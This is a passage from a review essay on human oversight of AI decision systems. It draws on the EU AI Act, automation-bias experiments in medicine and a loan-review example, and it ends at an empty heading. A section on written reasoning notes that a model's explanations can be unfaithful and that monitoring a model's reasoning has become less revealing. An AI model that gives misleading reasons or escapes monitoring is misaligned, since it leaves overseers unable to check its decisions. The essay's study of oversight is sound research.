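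Laux also wants more than one person to check some decisions. He suggests that the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches might guard against bad motives. To improve judgement, he thinks the rule needs a third person, because two are almost always too few to gain much from pooling their opinions. But members of larger groups can copy or amplify one another's mistakes. He would also let people appeal, consider making negligent overseers liable, and publish the results of tests of overseers' performance.

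Laux expects his principles to improve motives more than competence. An honest and accountable reviewer may still not recognise redundancy pay. He also notes that Green's tests are limited by their need for an agreed benchmark. It is easy to agree that deaths and injuries are bad, but much harder to agree on what makes a set of loan decisions fair.

### Control before the harm, oversight after it

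Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight, which laws often merge. Control is operational and takes place before or during a system's use to prevent failures. Oversight either detects and corrects failures afterwards or works at the level of policy. Their definition of oversight is narrower than the usual one, which also covers control.

A bank exercises control when its software blocks any approval based on a "salary" that was paid only once, or when an officer examines each file before the bank sends its decision. It exercises oversight when an auditor reviews last month's approvals, or when the board decides which loans the system may handle. Oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to control. For example, an alert about an odd income figure won't help the applicant unless somebody can hold the loan.

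Article 14 comes close to giving one person two very different jobs, because an overseer must be able to override a single output and also monitor the system for anomalies. To stop one bad loan, the officer needs the bank statement and a few minutes before the letter goes out. To discover that the system often misreads redundancy payments, she needs months of records from all 100 officers, some knowledge of statistics and time away from her queue. If she audits past approvals, she is also reviewing her own decisions.

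Manheim and Homewood cite research that found a company board cannot carry out control, monitoring and oversight all at once. The AI Act allows a bank to divide the work among several people, and Manheim and Homewood's distinction between the three tasks is a good reason to do so.

The boundary between control and oversight is partly a matter of choice. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory where a person inspects each finished product and rejects the bad ones. Managers can treat the inspector as part of the production system, in which case her work is control, or as a separate check on that system, in which case it is oversight. Either way, they should state which risks she is there to catch and how her inspection could fail.

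The paper suggests multiplying coverage, detection and remediation as a simple measure of an arrangement. Suppose officers open the bank statement in half of all files, notice 40 per cent of the misread payments in the statements they open, and get the decision corrected for 90 per cent of the errors they notice. The arrangement then fixes 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9, or 18 per cent, of these errors. Correcting every error they noticed would raise the figure only to 20 per cent, so the bank should work on coverage and detection first.

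### The people around the system

Most of these proposals treat the overseer as someone who already has the necessary skill or lacks it. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that both professional expertise and the capacity to oversee AI arise from people's relationships at work. She draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who find evidence for this view of expertise in radiology, policing, financial trading and law.

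A loan officer learns what redundancy pay looks like partly by asking the colleague at the next desk. Banks worries that a precise-looking score or a convincing written answer makes asking colleagues seem unnecessary. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did this. She infers that professionals who rely on such systems may become less tolerant of criticism from colleagues. This is plausible, but the study is about chatbots agreeing with their users, which credit scores don't do.

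Relations with developers also matter, because developers need to study how officers work, and officers can help correct data and monitor the model. Banks also includes relationships with the people affected by decisions. The loan applicant knows that his large payment was redundancy money, so a short conversation with him might reveal the error faster than an audit.

If Banks is right, a trial in which officers work alone may not predict how they will do in an office where they can consult one another. The bank could also weaken its oversight by moving officers to separate sites or cutting the time they have to talk, even if each officer is as well trained as before. Banks offers a theory and does not measure how many errors people catch under different working relationships.

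### Forbidding the use or removing the reviewer

An institution may conclude that nobody can supervise a particular use. Manheim and Homewood say that meaningful supervision is not always possible, and that a developer or deployer must make the case that its methods are sufficient for the risk. If it can't, the cautious choice is to forbid the use, much as Bainbridge advised against building a plant whose worst failures nobody could control. Manheim and Homewood are hopeful about limited, well-understood systems but doubt that control or oversight will be enough for many future autonomous ones. They accept that some harmless uses, arguably including a text adventure game, need no supervision.

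Forbidding a system can also do harm, because the alternative may be worse. In the trial, officers working alone made 80 mistakes in 400 files and the system made 40. A ban would be easier to justify if the system's mistakes were more serious, harder to reverse or concentrated on one group of people.

*Humans Out of the Loop* (Himmelreich, 2026) takes the opposite view and argues for removing the reviewer. It claims that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they are less likely to follow an AI system's advice when it would help them most. It concludes that decision-makers who know this about themselves should commit in advance to deferring to the system. Green allows something similar for trustworthy algorithms and decisions that need little discretion, and warns that too much human involvement in these cases could make decisions worse.

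A fully automated lender would need to audit its results. It could learn about bad approvals from defaults, but to find wrongful refusals it would have to lend to some applicants its system rejected and see whether they repaid. It would also need a way to detect situations that were new to the system, because a promise always to defer applies in those situations too.

Involving a person in a decision also serves purposes other than accuracy. In the legal scholar Melanie Fink's view, people are not great at double-checking an algorithm's accuracy, but they can give those affected the "ear" they are entitled to (reported in Leiden University, 2026). A lender could therefore automate its first decision on a loan and pay people to hear applicants who object.

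### Institutions may not understand the system either

An institution that controls an AI system still needs people who can understand the system. Manheim and Homewood point out that auditing a system's logs is useful only if the auditors can work out what happened. Adding reviewers can catch one person's careless mistakes, but not mistakes that none of the reviewers understands.

Defenders of institutional oversight can reply that a test measures a system's errors even if nobody knows what causes them. This is an advantage, but tests can easily miss rare faults. If the system misreads a redundancy payment in one application in 500, a random sample of 400 files has about a 45 per cent chance of including none of these errors. The agency could add applications with redundancy payments to the sample, but only if someone had already thought to check them.

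Government agencies would also need people who can run these tests. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes audit units inside American agencies, inspectors general who investigate failures and check the internal audits, and central review for the systems with the greatest impact. It says that internal audit is necessary but not sufficient, and that it's unclear where some of the technical capacity should be located.

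Knowing a system's flaws is not enough either. Detroit's police chief knew that his department's facial recognition system was nearly always wrong, and the department used it anyway.

Another objection is that review of many cases comes too late for the person harmed. An analyst may discover the redundancy problem after 50 people have defaulted, and fixing the system won't repair their credit records. Manheim and Homewood accept that later review is limited by whether anyone can reverse the harm. A bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent payment, but it can't give a refused applicant a house that someone else has since bought. This is a strong reason to keep some control before each decision, which Green allows where tests show that such control works.

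### When approval becomes paperwork

Institutional oversight can fail in the same way as the officer's sign-off, with people completing every step but checking very little. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) welcomes recent efforts by American states such as Maryland and Texas to require inventories of AI systems, impact assessments and human review. He warns that such review can still become "procedural theater". *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this "fictional human oversight" and treats it as a failure of organisational control.

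When auditors test a control, they distinguish between its design, its implementation and its operating effectiveness. A commentary on Mondaq applies this useful distinction to AI. Design concerns whether the control would work if people followed it, implementation whether the organisation has put it in place, and operating effectiveness whether it worked over a period of time.

The bank's rule that an officer must review every loan can fail in three ways. The design is poor if the officer's screen shows only a score, because even a careful review could not reveal the misread payment. If the bank plans to add the statement to the screen but never installs the update, the design is good but the implementation has failed. If the bank installs the update but officers have 300 files to clear by five o'clock, the review may still catch almost nothing.

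A signed approval is weak evidence that a control works in practice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends that organisations require reasons for agreeing with a system as well as for disagreeing, and audit a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. An auditor who looks only at overrides would miss the redundancy loan, because the officer approved it.

Green's own procedure has to pass the same tests. Its design would be weak if the trial measured officers only while the system was new to them, so Spatola wants agencies to test whether staff can still detect failures after repeated exposure. Its implementation would fail if the council learned about the system only after the agency had started using it. The provider might also update the model after the vote, leaving the agency with a valid approval for a system it no longer uses. Mondaq therefore recommends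 specifying what triggers a control, including whether a material change to the model requires a new review.

Operating effectiveness is hardest to judge for the council itself. If it has approved 40 systems and rejected none, the proposals may all have been good, or the council may not have read any of them properly. An auditor could adapt Spain's forced-error test by submitting a proposal with a serious known fault, such as a trial that left out the system's errors, and checking whether anyone on the council noticed before the vote.

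## Whether operators notice when the system is wrong

Planted errors reveal how many bad recommendations an officer catches, but an officer who rejected everything would catch them all and be useless. Whether her review does more good than harm depends on three proportions. Let e be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, h the share of those wrong outputs that she catches and corrects, and f the share of right outputs that she wrongly overturns. For every 100 outputs, she removes 100 × e × h errors and adds 100 × (1 − e) × f new ones. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

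h / f > (1 − e) / e

Suppose the bank makes 10,000 loan decisions a year and the system gets 5 per cent of them wrong, so 500 are wrong and 9,500 are right. The officers catch 40 per cent of the wrong ones, which removes 200 errors. They overturn only 3 per cent of the right ones, but that creates 285 new errors, so the bank ends up with 585 errors instead of 500. The officers were about 13 times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one, but they needed to be more than 19 times as likely to reduce the total number of errors.

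A more accurate system sets a harder test, because there are fewer errors to catch and more right answers to spoil. Here are the same officers with three different systems:

| System's error rate | Errors without review | Errors caught | Errors created | Errors with review | h/f must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 270 | 870 | 9 |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 285 | 585 | 19 |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 297 | 357 | 99 |

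This condition is equivalent to e > f / (h + f). For these officers, the threshold is 3/43, or about 7 per cent. If the system is wrong less often than that, their review adds more errors than it corrects.

Officers would probably overturn fewer decisions if they knew the system was nearly always right. But even if they still caught 40 per cent of the errors made by the system with a 1 per cent error rate, they could overturn only about 40 of its 9,900 right decisions before the result contained more errors than the system would make alone. They may also catch a smaller share of the errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on supervising AI where mistakes are costly, notes that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. It also cites Bastani and Cachon, who show that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

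The formula assumes that all errors are equally harmful. If a bad loan does far more harm than a wrongful refusal, a review that increases the number of errors could still be worth having. The formula also counts an error as caught only if the officer replaces it with the right answer. Rejecting a wrong answer always leaves the right one when the only options are approving and refusing, but a doctor can reject one wrong diagnosis and settle on another.

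Most of the experiments below come from medicine, where researchers can compare people's answers with an established diagnosis.

### A system that gets steadily worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment in which 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. Participants received recommendations from what they believed was an AI system, which the instructions said had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. The researchers had edited the recommendations so that nine of the first ten were correct, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

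Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The others had to classify the sound and rate their confidence before they saw the recommendation, and could then change their answer. This second procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last, where every recommendation from the system was wrong. This is partly a success for human oversight, since participants were more accurate than the system alone in each of the last three blocks.

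But they would have done better without the system. One group answered once before seeing the advice, and the accuracy of those first answers, a measure of unaided ability, stayed roughly stable throughout. In the last three blocks, participants' final answers were less accurate than those first answers. The comparison is weaker for the other group, because nobody measured its unaided ability.

In the first block, participants also rejected correct recommendations. The system was right on 90 per cent of the recordings and the participants on 81 per cent. The system made only one wrong recommendation in the block, but participants averaged nearly two mistakes each, so they must have overturned at least 9 per cent of the right recommendations.

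Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight could count as successful if the person and the system together do better than the system alone, or if they do at least as well as the person alone. Participants did not meet the first standard when the system was good, or the second when it was bad. The break-even formula tests only the first. A hospital that relied on it could conclude that its doctors were improving on a failing system and miss that it should have switched the system off.

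After the experiment, only six participants (12.5 per cent) mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5 per cent said they had noticed the decline. Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a scale from 1 to 5, although by then the system was always wrong. A participant who noticed this could have scored 100 per cent in that block by choosing the opposite of every recommendation.

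Cognitive forcing did not improve accuracy overall, although Schlicker and colleagues had expected it to help and Green had named this kind of procedure among the more promising designs. In the last block, participants who judged before seeing the advice got 52 per cent right, and those who saw the advice first got 65 per cent. Half of the recordings were normal and half abnormal, so 52 per cent is about what random guessing would achieve.

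One possible explanation, which Schlicker and colleagues offer only tentatively, is that participants blamed themselves. Among those who judged first, confidence in their own unaided answers fell sooner than trust in the system, even though these answers were no less accurate than before. Someone who believes the system is 96 per cent accurate may reasonably take a disagreement as a sign that she is wrong. The groups had 24 people each, and the gap between them in the last block was little more than one recording per person, so the experiment is better evidence that judging first didn't help than that it does harm.

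The participants were also less expert than the word "physicians" in the paper suggests. Over a third (18 people) were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors in specialist training, and only 11 were experienced doctors. The study found no effect of experience on the results, but with so few experienced doctors it could easily have missed a real effect.

Every participant also went through the blocks in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the result in the last block came from the mismatched pictures. Participants had only the recording and a few facts about the patient, while a doctor on a ward could examine the patient and look at other signs.

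### One wrong output or a failing system

Catching one wrong output, such as the misread redundancy payment, is a different skill from noticing that the system has deteriorated, which requires an officer to compare its errors over time. When the system gave a wrong recommendation in the final block of the heart-sound experiment, participants still answered correctly more than half the time, yet most of them never realised that the system had failed.

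One person's caseload is often too small to show that a system's error rate has changed. Suppose a bank officer reads 100 files a week, the system gets 5 per cent wrong and she catches 40 per cent of those errors. She corrects two files in an average week. If the system's error rate doubles, she corrects four on average. But even at the original error rate, she would correct four or more in about one week in seven by chance, so a week like that would not seem strange. A bank that added up the corrections of 100 such officers would see the weekly total rise from about 200 to about 400.

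*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Sánchez notes that hospitals had been using it routinely without recognising how poor it was, because clinicians see alerts for one patient at a time. Even a doctor who correctly dismissed nearly every false alarm might not know how many cases the system had missed.

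Unlike the other experiments described here, the heart-sound experiment tests both kinds of noticing. In the others, people received a mix of right and wrong advice, so the results show how well people catch single errors but provide little evidence about whether an operator would notice a faulty software update.

### Wrong advice from machines and from people

One might expect training to help people catch single errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

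The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, along with their usual reference sources. One group could see the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other group, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

Assessors scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with sound recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the group with faulty ones averaged 73.3 per cent, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases and the second group's in 76.1 per cent. These averages cover all six cases, but the second group received faulty recommendations in only three. If it did as well as the first group on the other three, its loss on the cases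 with errors was about twice the average gap.

Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so it shows that training did not prevent the harm, but not whether training reduced it. The trial also had no group without advice, so part of the gap may exist because sound recommendations helped the first group, not because faulty ones harmed the second.

Zwaan and colleagues object, more fundamentally, that any wrong information would have this effect. If they are right, the physicians might have done just as badly with a mistaken note from a colleague, and the trial is not evidence that they are especially likely to be misled by machines. The trial cannot settle this because all the wrong advice came from the same source.

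In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with diagnostic advice, which was wrong for two of them. All of the advice came from human experts, but some participants believed it came from an AI system and others believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

Wrong advice made both groups of physicians much less accurate, whatever its supposed source. The radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but they were no less likely to be misled by it. This supports Zwaan and colleagues' objection, at least for advice on X-rays.

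The physicians differed a great deal. About 28 per cent of the radiologists rejected both pieces of wrong advice, and almost as many got both cases wrong. Among the other physicians, 17 per cent rejected both and 42 per cent got both wrong. None of the personal characteristics that Gaube, Suresh and colleagues measured, such as years of experience, significantly predicted who would be misled. A hospital would therefore have trouble choosing good supervisors from CVs and would have to test the candidates.

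Whether a loan officer defers to machines in particular or to advice from anyone makes no difference to an applicant who was wrongly refused, but it matters more for the law. Article 14 requires providers to enable operators to be aware of automation bias in particular. If people tend to follow any advice, a warning about machines addresses only part of the problem, and a second human reviewer who has seen the first one's decision may be just as easy to mislead.

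### What followed the mammography study

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence that experience does not fully protect people from being misled by a system's errors. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions from what they thought was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

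When the suggestion was right, readers at every level of experience rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced readers got 20 per cent right, the moderately experienced 25 per cent and the very experienced 46 per cent. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that he had expected less experienced readers to be influenced but was surprised that highly experienced ones were too.

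The system was simulated, and it was wrong far more often than one a hospital would use. The experiment also had no unaided readings for comparison, so the radiologists might have given some of the wrong ratings even without the system.

A later study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), found that experience gave more protection. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63 per cent of readings without the AI and 23 per cent with it. The figure fell from 60 to 47 per cent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 per cent for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the study can't establish that experts are unaffected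 by false alarms.

When a system misses a problem, the operator has nothing on the screen to question, whereas a false alarm at least gives her something to inspect. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent when they worked alone and 39 per cent when they had its help. These errors of omission suggest that an operator's ability to catch errors depends partly on the system she supervises. The bank can't assume that an officer who finds seven in ten forged payslips on her own will find the same share of those the system has passed. The study was small, though, and deliberately included an unusually high number of AI errors.

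*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looked for a general pattern in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, in medicine and many other fields. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper compares performance using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of their standard deviation.

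On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination did worse than the AI alone in experiments where the AI was stronger (g = −0.54), but better than either alone where people were stronger (g = 0.46).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier study. When identifying fake hotel reviews, participants were 55 per cent accurate alone, the AI was 73 per cent accurate, and together they reached 69 per cent. When classifying pictures of birds, participants were 81 per cent accurate alone, the AI was 73 per cent accurate, and together they reached 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Systems are usually installed because they do the job better than the staff, so if they are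 right, the staff may often be poor judges of when to trust the system.

Researchers have since questioned how much these experiments reveal about what people can do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned whether their answers had been right. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 tasks with no practice. Compared with whichever was better alone, combining people and AI had an estimated effect of −0.17 without feedback and 0.12 with it. Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and none of the studies had varied feedback experimentally, so Berger and colleagues call the evidence tentative.

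They also cite an objection by Hullman, Kale and Hartline, who say that many such experiments do not give even an ideally rational participant a way to identify the right answer. It would be unfair to call participants in those experiments biased for answering wrongly. The objection applies less to the heart-sound experiment, because the participants' unaided answers show that they could have done better.

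The loan officer also gets little feedback on her decisions, so an experiment that gives participants no feedback may resemble her job fairly well, even if it underestimates what people could learn if they had it.

### Doctors who kept their own opinion

Operators don't always follow the machine. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Küper, Lodde and colleagues asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant. The dermatologists gave an answer on a sliding scale, saw the AI's answer and could then move the slider. They knew the AI was about 80 per cent accurate. It was wrong on five of the 24 lesions.

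The dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice, which is evidence that people do not simply follow whatever appears on the screen. The difference was statistically significant but very small. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 86 per cent of the time.

The dermatologists' main problem was that they relied on the AI too little. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer only 10 per cent of the time. Their average accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65 per cent, while the AI alone was right on 79 per cent of the lesions. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less.

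Küper and colleagues' counts also show why a missed error is not always due to automation bias. In 625 cases, both the AI and the dermatologist's final answer were wrong. The dermatologist had already been wrong before seeing the AI's advice in 543 of these cases, and had abandoned a right answer in only 82. Much of the apparent deference to AI may therefore be ordinary difficulty with the task. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues with 40 clinicians diagnosing torn knee ligaments, in which automation bias accounted for less than half (45.5 per cent) of the errors they made with AI help.

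In earlier studies of skin lesions, doctors deferred to the AI more. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* (2020) found that when 12 dermatologists had been right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer 39 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent in Küper and colleagues' study. Their overall accuracy still rose from 65 to 74 per cent, because the AI helped them more often than it misled them. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), a survey of 50 general practitioners, found that only 10 per cent disagreed with a wrong diagnosis from a fictitious AI tool. Those who knew some dermatology did better.

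*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) gives more direct estimates of both rates in the break-even formula. The researchers asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to accept or reject AI recommendations for 21 written cases, 11 of which had deliberately wrong recommendations. After each case, participants won or lost points and learned whether the recommendation had been correct.

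The participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16 per cent of the right ones. They reported less trust in the wrong recommendations, so some had doubts they did not act on. Review still helped because the system was wrong so often. Accepting everything would have produced 748 errors, and the participants made 486. These figures are approximate because the researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections.

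The formula gives the error rate above which review by each of these groups would reduce errors:

| Study | Reviewers | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs overturned | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 20% | 51% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced radiologists | 46% | 18% | 28% |
| Küper and colleagues | Dermatologists | 44% | 30% | 40% |
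| Choudhury and colleagues | Nurses and physicians | 50% | 16% | 25% |

No bank would buy a system that was wrong on a quarter of its loans, so if its officers reviewed like any of these groups, they would add more errors than they corrected. But they may well not review that way. These rates depend on how hard the cases are and how often the system is wrong, and people might overturn far fewer right answers from a system they knew to be reliable. Küper and colleagues also counted answers near the middle of the scale as wrong, so their 30 per cent includes dermatologists who were only unsure.

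### From the laboratory to the clinic

Results from real screening programmes are much more encouraging. Sánchez summarises the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read by two radiologists as usual or with AI support. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44 per cent fewer readings. The rate of cancers discovered between screening rounds was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. A higher rate with AI would have been a warning that readers were missing more cancers.

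Routine use elsewhere has had similar results. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025), detection in Denmark's programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI, while false positives fell from 2.4 to 1.6 per cent. A German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and radiologists recalled about the same share of women for further tests in both groups.

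These results make it hard to argue that automation bias cancels out the benefits of AI in breast screening. But they don't show that radiologists catch the AI's errors, because a good system could raise detection even if radiologists corrected almost none of its errors. To find out, researchers would have to compare the radiologists' final decisions with the AI's own, or look separately at the cancers the AI missed.

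Laboratory experiments can understate or overstate how well operators catch errors. Participants know that nobody will be harmed if they are careless, and they usually can't examine the patient or ask a colleague, so they may catch fewer errors than they would at work. But they also see far more errors than they would in practice, in a short session and without other demands on their attention. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) describes radiologists reading hundreds of images a week, most of which show no cancer. A wrong output is much easier to miss there than in an experiment where almost a third of the suggestions are wrong.

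The type of task probably matters as well. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it marks a spot the doctor can quickly inspect, and less when it offers a conclusion that takes as much reasoning to check as to reach. In a randomised trial he reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, those without it scored 74 per cent, and GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little from GPT-4, so his explanation is still a hypothesis.

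If he is right, the loan officer might catch most misread payments but few wrong risk scores, and an average of the two rates would not describe either.

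## Whether explanations, training and machine help restore understanding

A loan officer who misses errors made by her bank's AI system may lack something the bank could supply, such as the reasons for a recommendation, a warning about doubtful files, a better screen, a course on AI or a second machine that looks for mistakes. Researchers have tested most of these remedies, but they have usually measured whether people's answers improve rather than whether people understand the system. If a reliable alarm went off whenever the system misread a payment, the officer would make better decisions without learning how the system reads bank statements.

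### Explanations to check and explanations that persuade

Suppose the bank statement of the man with the redundancy payment covers three months and shows three wages of €2,000 and one payment of €9,000. The system divides the total by three and gets a monthly income of €5,000. An explanation that listed the four payments and linked each one to its line in the statement would let the officer find the mistake in seconds. An explanation that called his income "strong and stable" might sound just as helpful, but she couldn't check it, and it might make her more confident in the wrong answer.

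Green found in 2022 that earlier research on explanations was mostly discouraging. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) helps explain why. In its experiment, explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. When the model was wrong, participants were right 21.8 per cent of the time with neither an explanation nor sources, 17.2 per cent with only an explanation, 31.8 per cent with only sources, and 23.1 per cent with both. Adding an explanation therefore cancelled most of the benefit of the sources. However, sources alone were less effective at getting people to accept right answers, and participants who saw only sources still missed more than two thirds of the model's mistakes.

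People don't always use the evidence they have. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a fact-checking task in which raters saw the model's verdict along with its evidence and reasoning. On the examples the model got wrong, these raters did worse than people who had no help.

### Three formats for a diagnosis

A more recent experiment had better results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice, with its mistakes left in, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

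| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses they followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for its first choice | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was sound. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so physicians stop considering others.

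They also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot and correct the model's errors. The last column only partly supports this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning rejected wrong diagnoses far more often than those who saw the list, but about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. Compared with a diagnosis alone, the reasoning mainly made them more willing to accept right answers, which is still better than increasing their trust in right and wrong answers alike.

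The comparison isn't entirely fair either, because GPT-4 was more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy. But when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at patients for whom GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit. This check removed the patients for whom the format could have made the most difference, so it doesn't prove that the benefit was illusory.

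Logic failures, in which the model reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, are a bigger worry. When GPT-4 did this, radiologists who saw its step-by-step explanations still followed its diagnosis 94 per cent of the time. They may have recognised that the diagnosis was right, and following it did the patient no harm. But a loan officer who reviewed explanations in this way would also accept a refusal that was correct but based on the applicant's postcode.

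### Why written reasoning is an uncertain guide

A language model's step-by-step reasoning may not be an accurate record of how it reached its answer. The model generates its explanation as it generates any other text, and the explanation can leave out things that influenced the answer. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge evidence that explanations can be unfaithful to a model's decision, in which case they are little help in verifying its reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI also acknowledged reduced monitorability, which broadly means that monitoring a model, including reading its reasoning, reveals less about what it is doing.

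For example, the bank's system might refuse an applicant because of her postcode but give her high outgoings as the reason. The officer checks the outgoings, finds that they are too high, and agrees with the refusal. The officer has confirmed that the refusal was right, but not that the system based it on the outgoings.

An analyst could find out more by changing only the postcode and running the application again. If the score changes, the postcode mattered, regardless of the explanation given. This test requires access to the system and some idea of what to change, and an officer may have neither.

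Institutions can also review explanations in bulk. *ExCritique* (2026) presents a visual tool for this. In a short controlled study, people who used it found more problematic explanations than people who used a simpler tool. However, a reviewer could still approve an explanation that is sensible and accurate about the applicant but unrelated to the real cause of the decision.

### A traffic light for doubtful advice

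A prompt to think harder is less demanding for the operator than an explanation. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested one on 72 doctors who had already had AI training. The doctors worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six.

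Half of the trial's design came from the team's earlier work, in which wrong advice misled doctors despite their training. The new part was a behavioural nudge, a small change to the screen that steers attention without removing any options. The control group saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The treatment group also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests, and a score and a coloured light for each recommendation.

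According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software set the light's colour from the average of the three ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100 per cent, and green only at 100 per cent.

Doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true effect could be anything from barely noticeable to very large. The score averages all six cases, so it doesn't separate errors that doctors caught from sound advice that they rejected. The treatment group received both the light and the accuracy figure, so the trial can't show which one made the difference.

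The errors the researchers planted in the advice may also have made the light look better than it would be in practice, because a model that could solve the case would have a good chance of detecting them. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, GPT-5.1 may make the same one and rate the bad advice highly. The other two models might too if they were trained on similar material.

At the bank, a red light on the redundancy file would give the officer a reason to open the statement, but she would still have to work out what was wrong. A green light could be worse than no light, because the output of three models would reassure her that there was nothing to find.

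### Who should judge first

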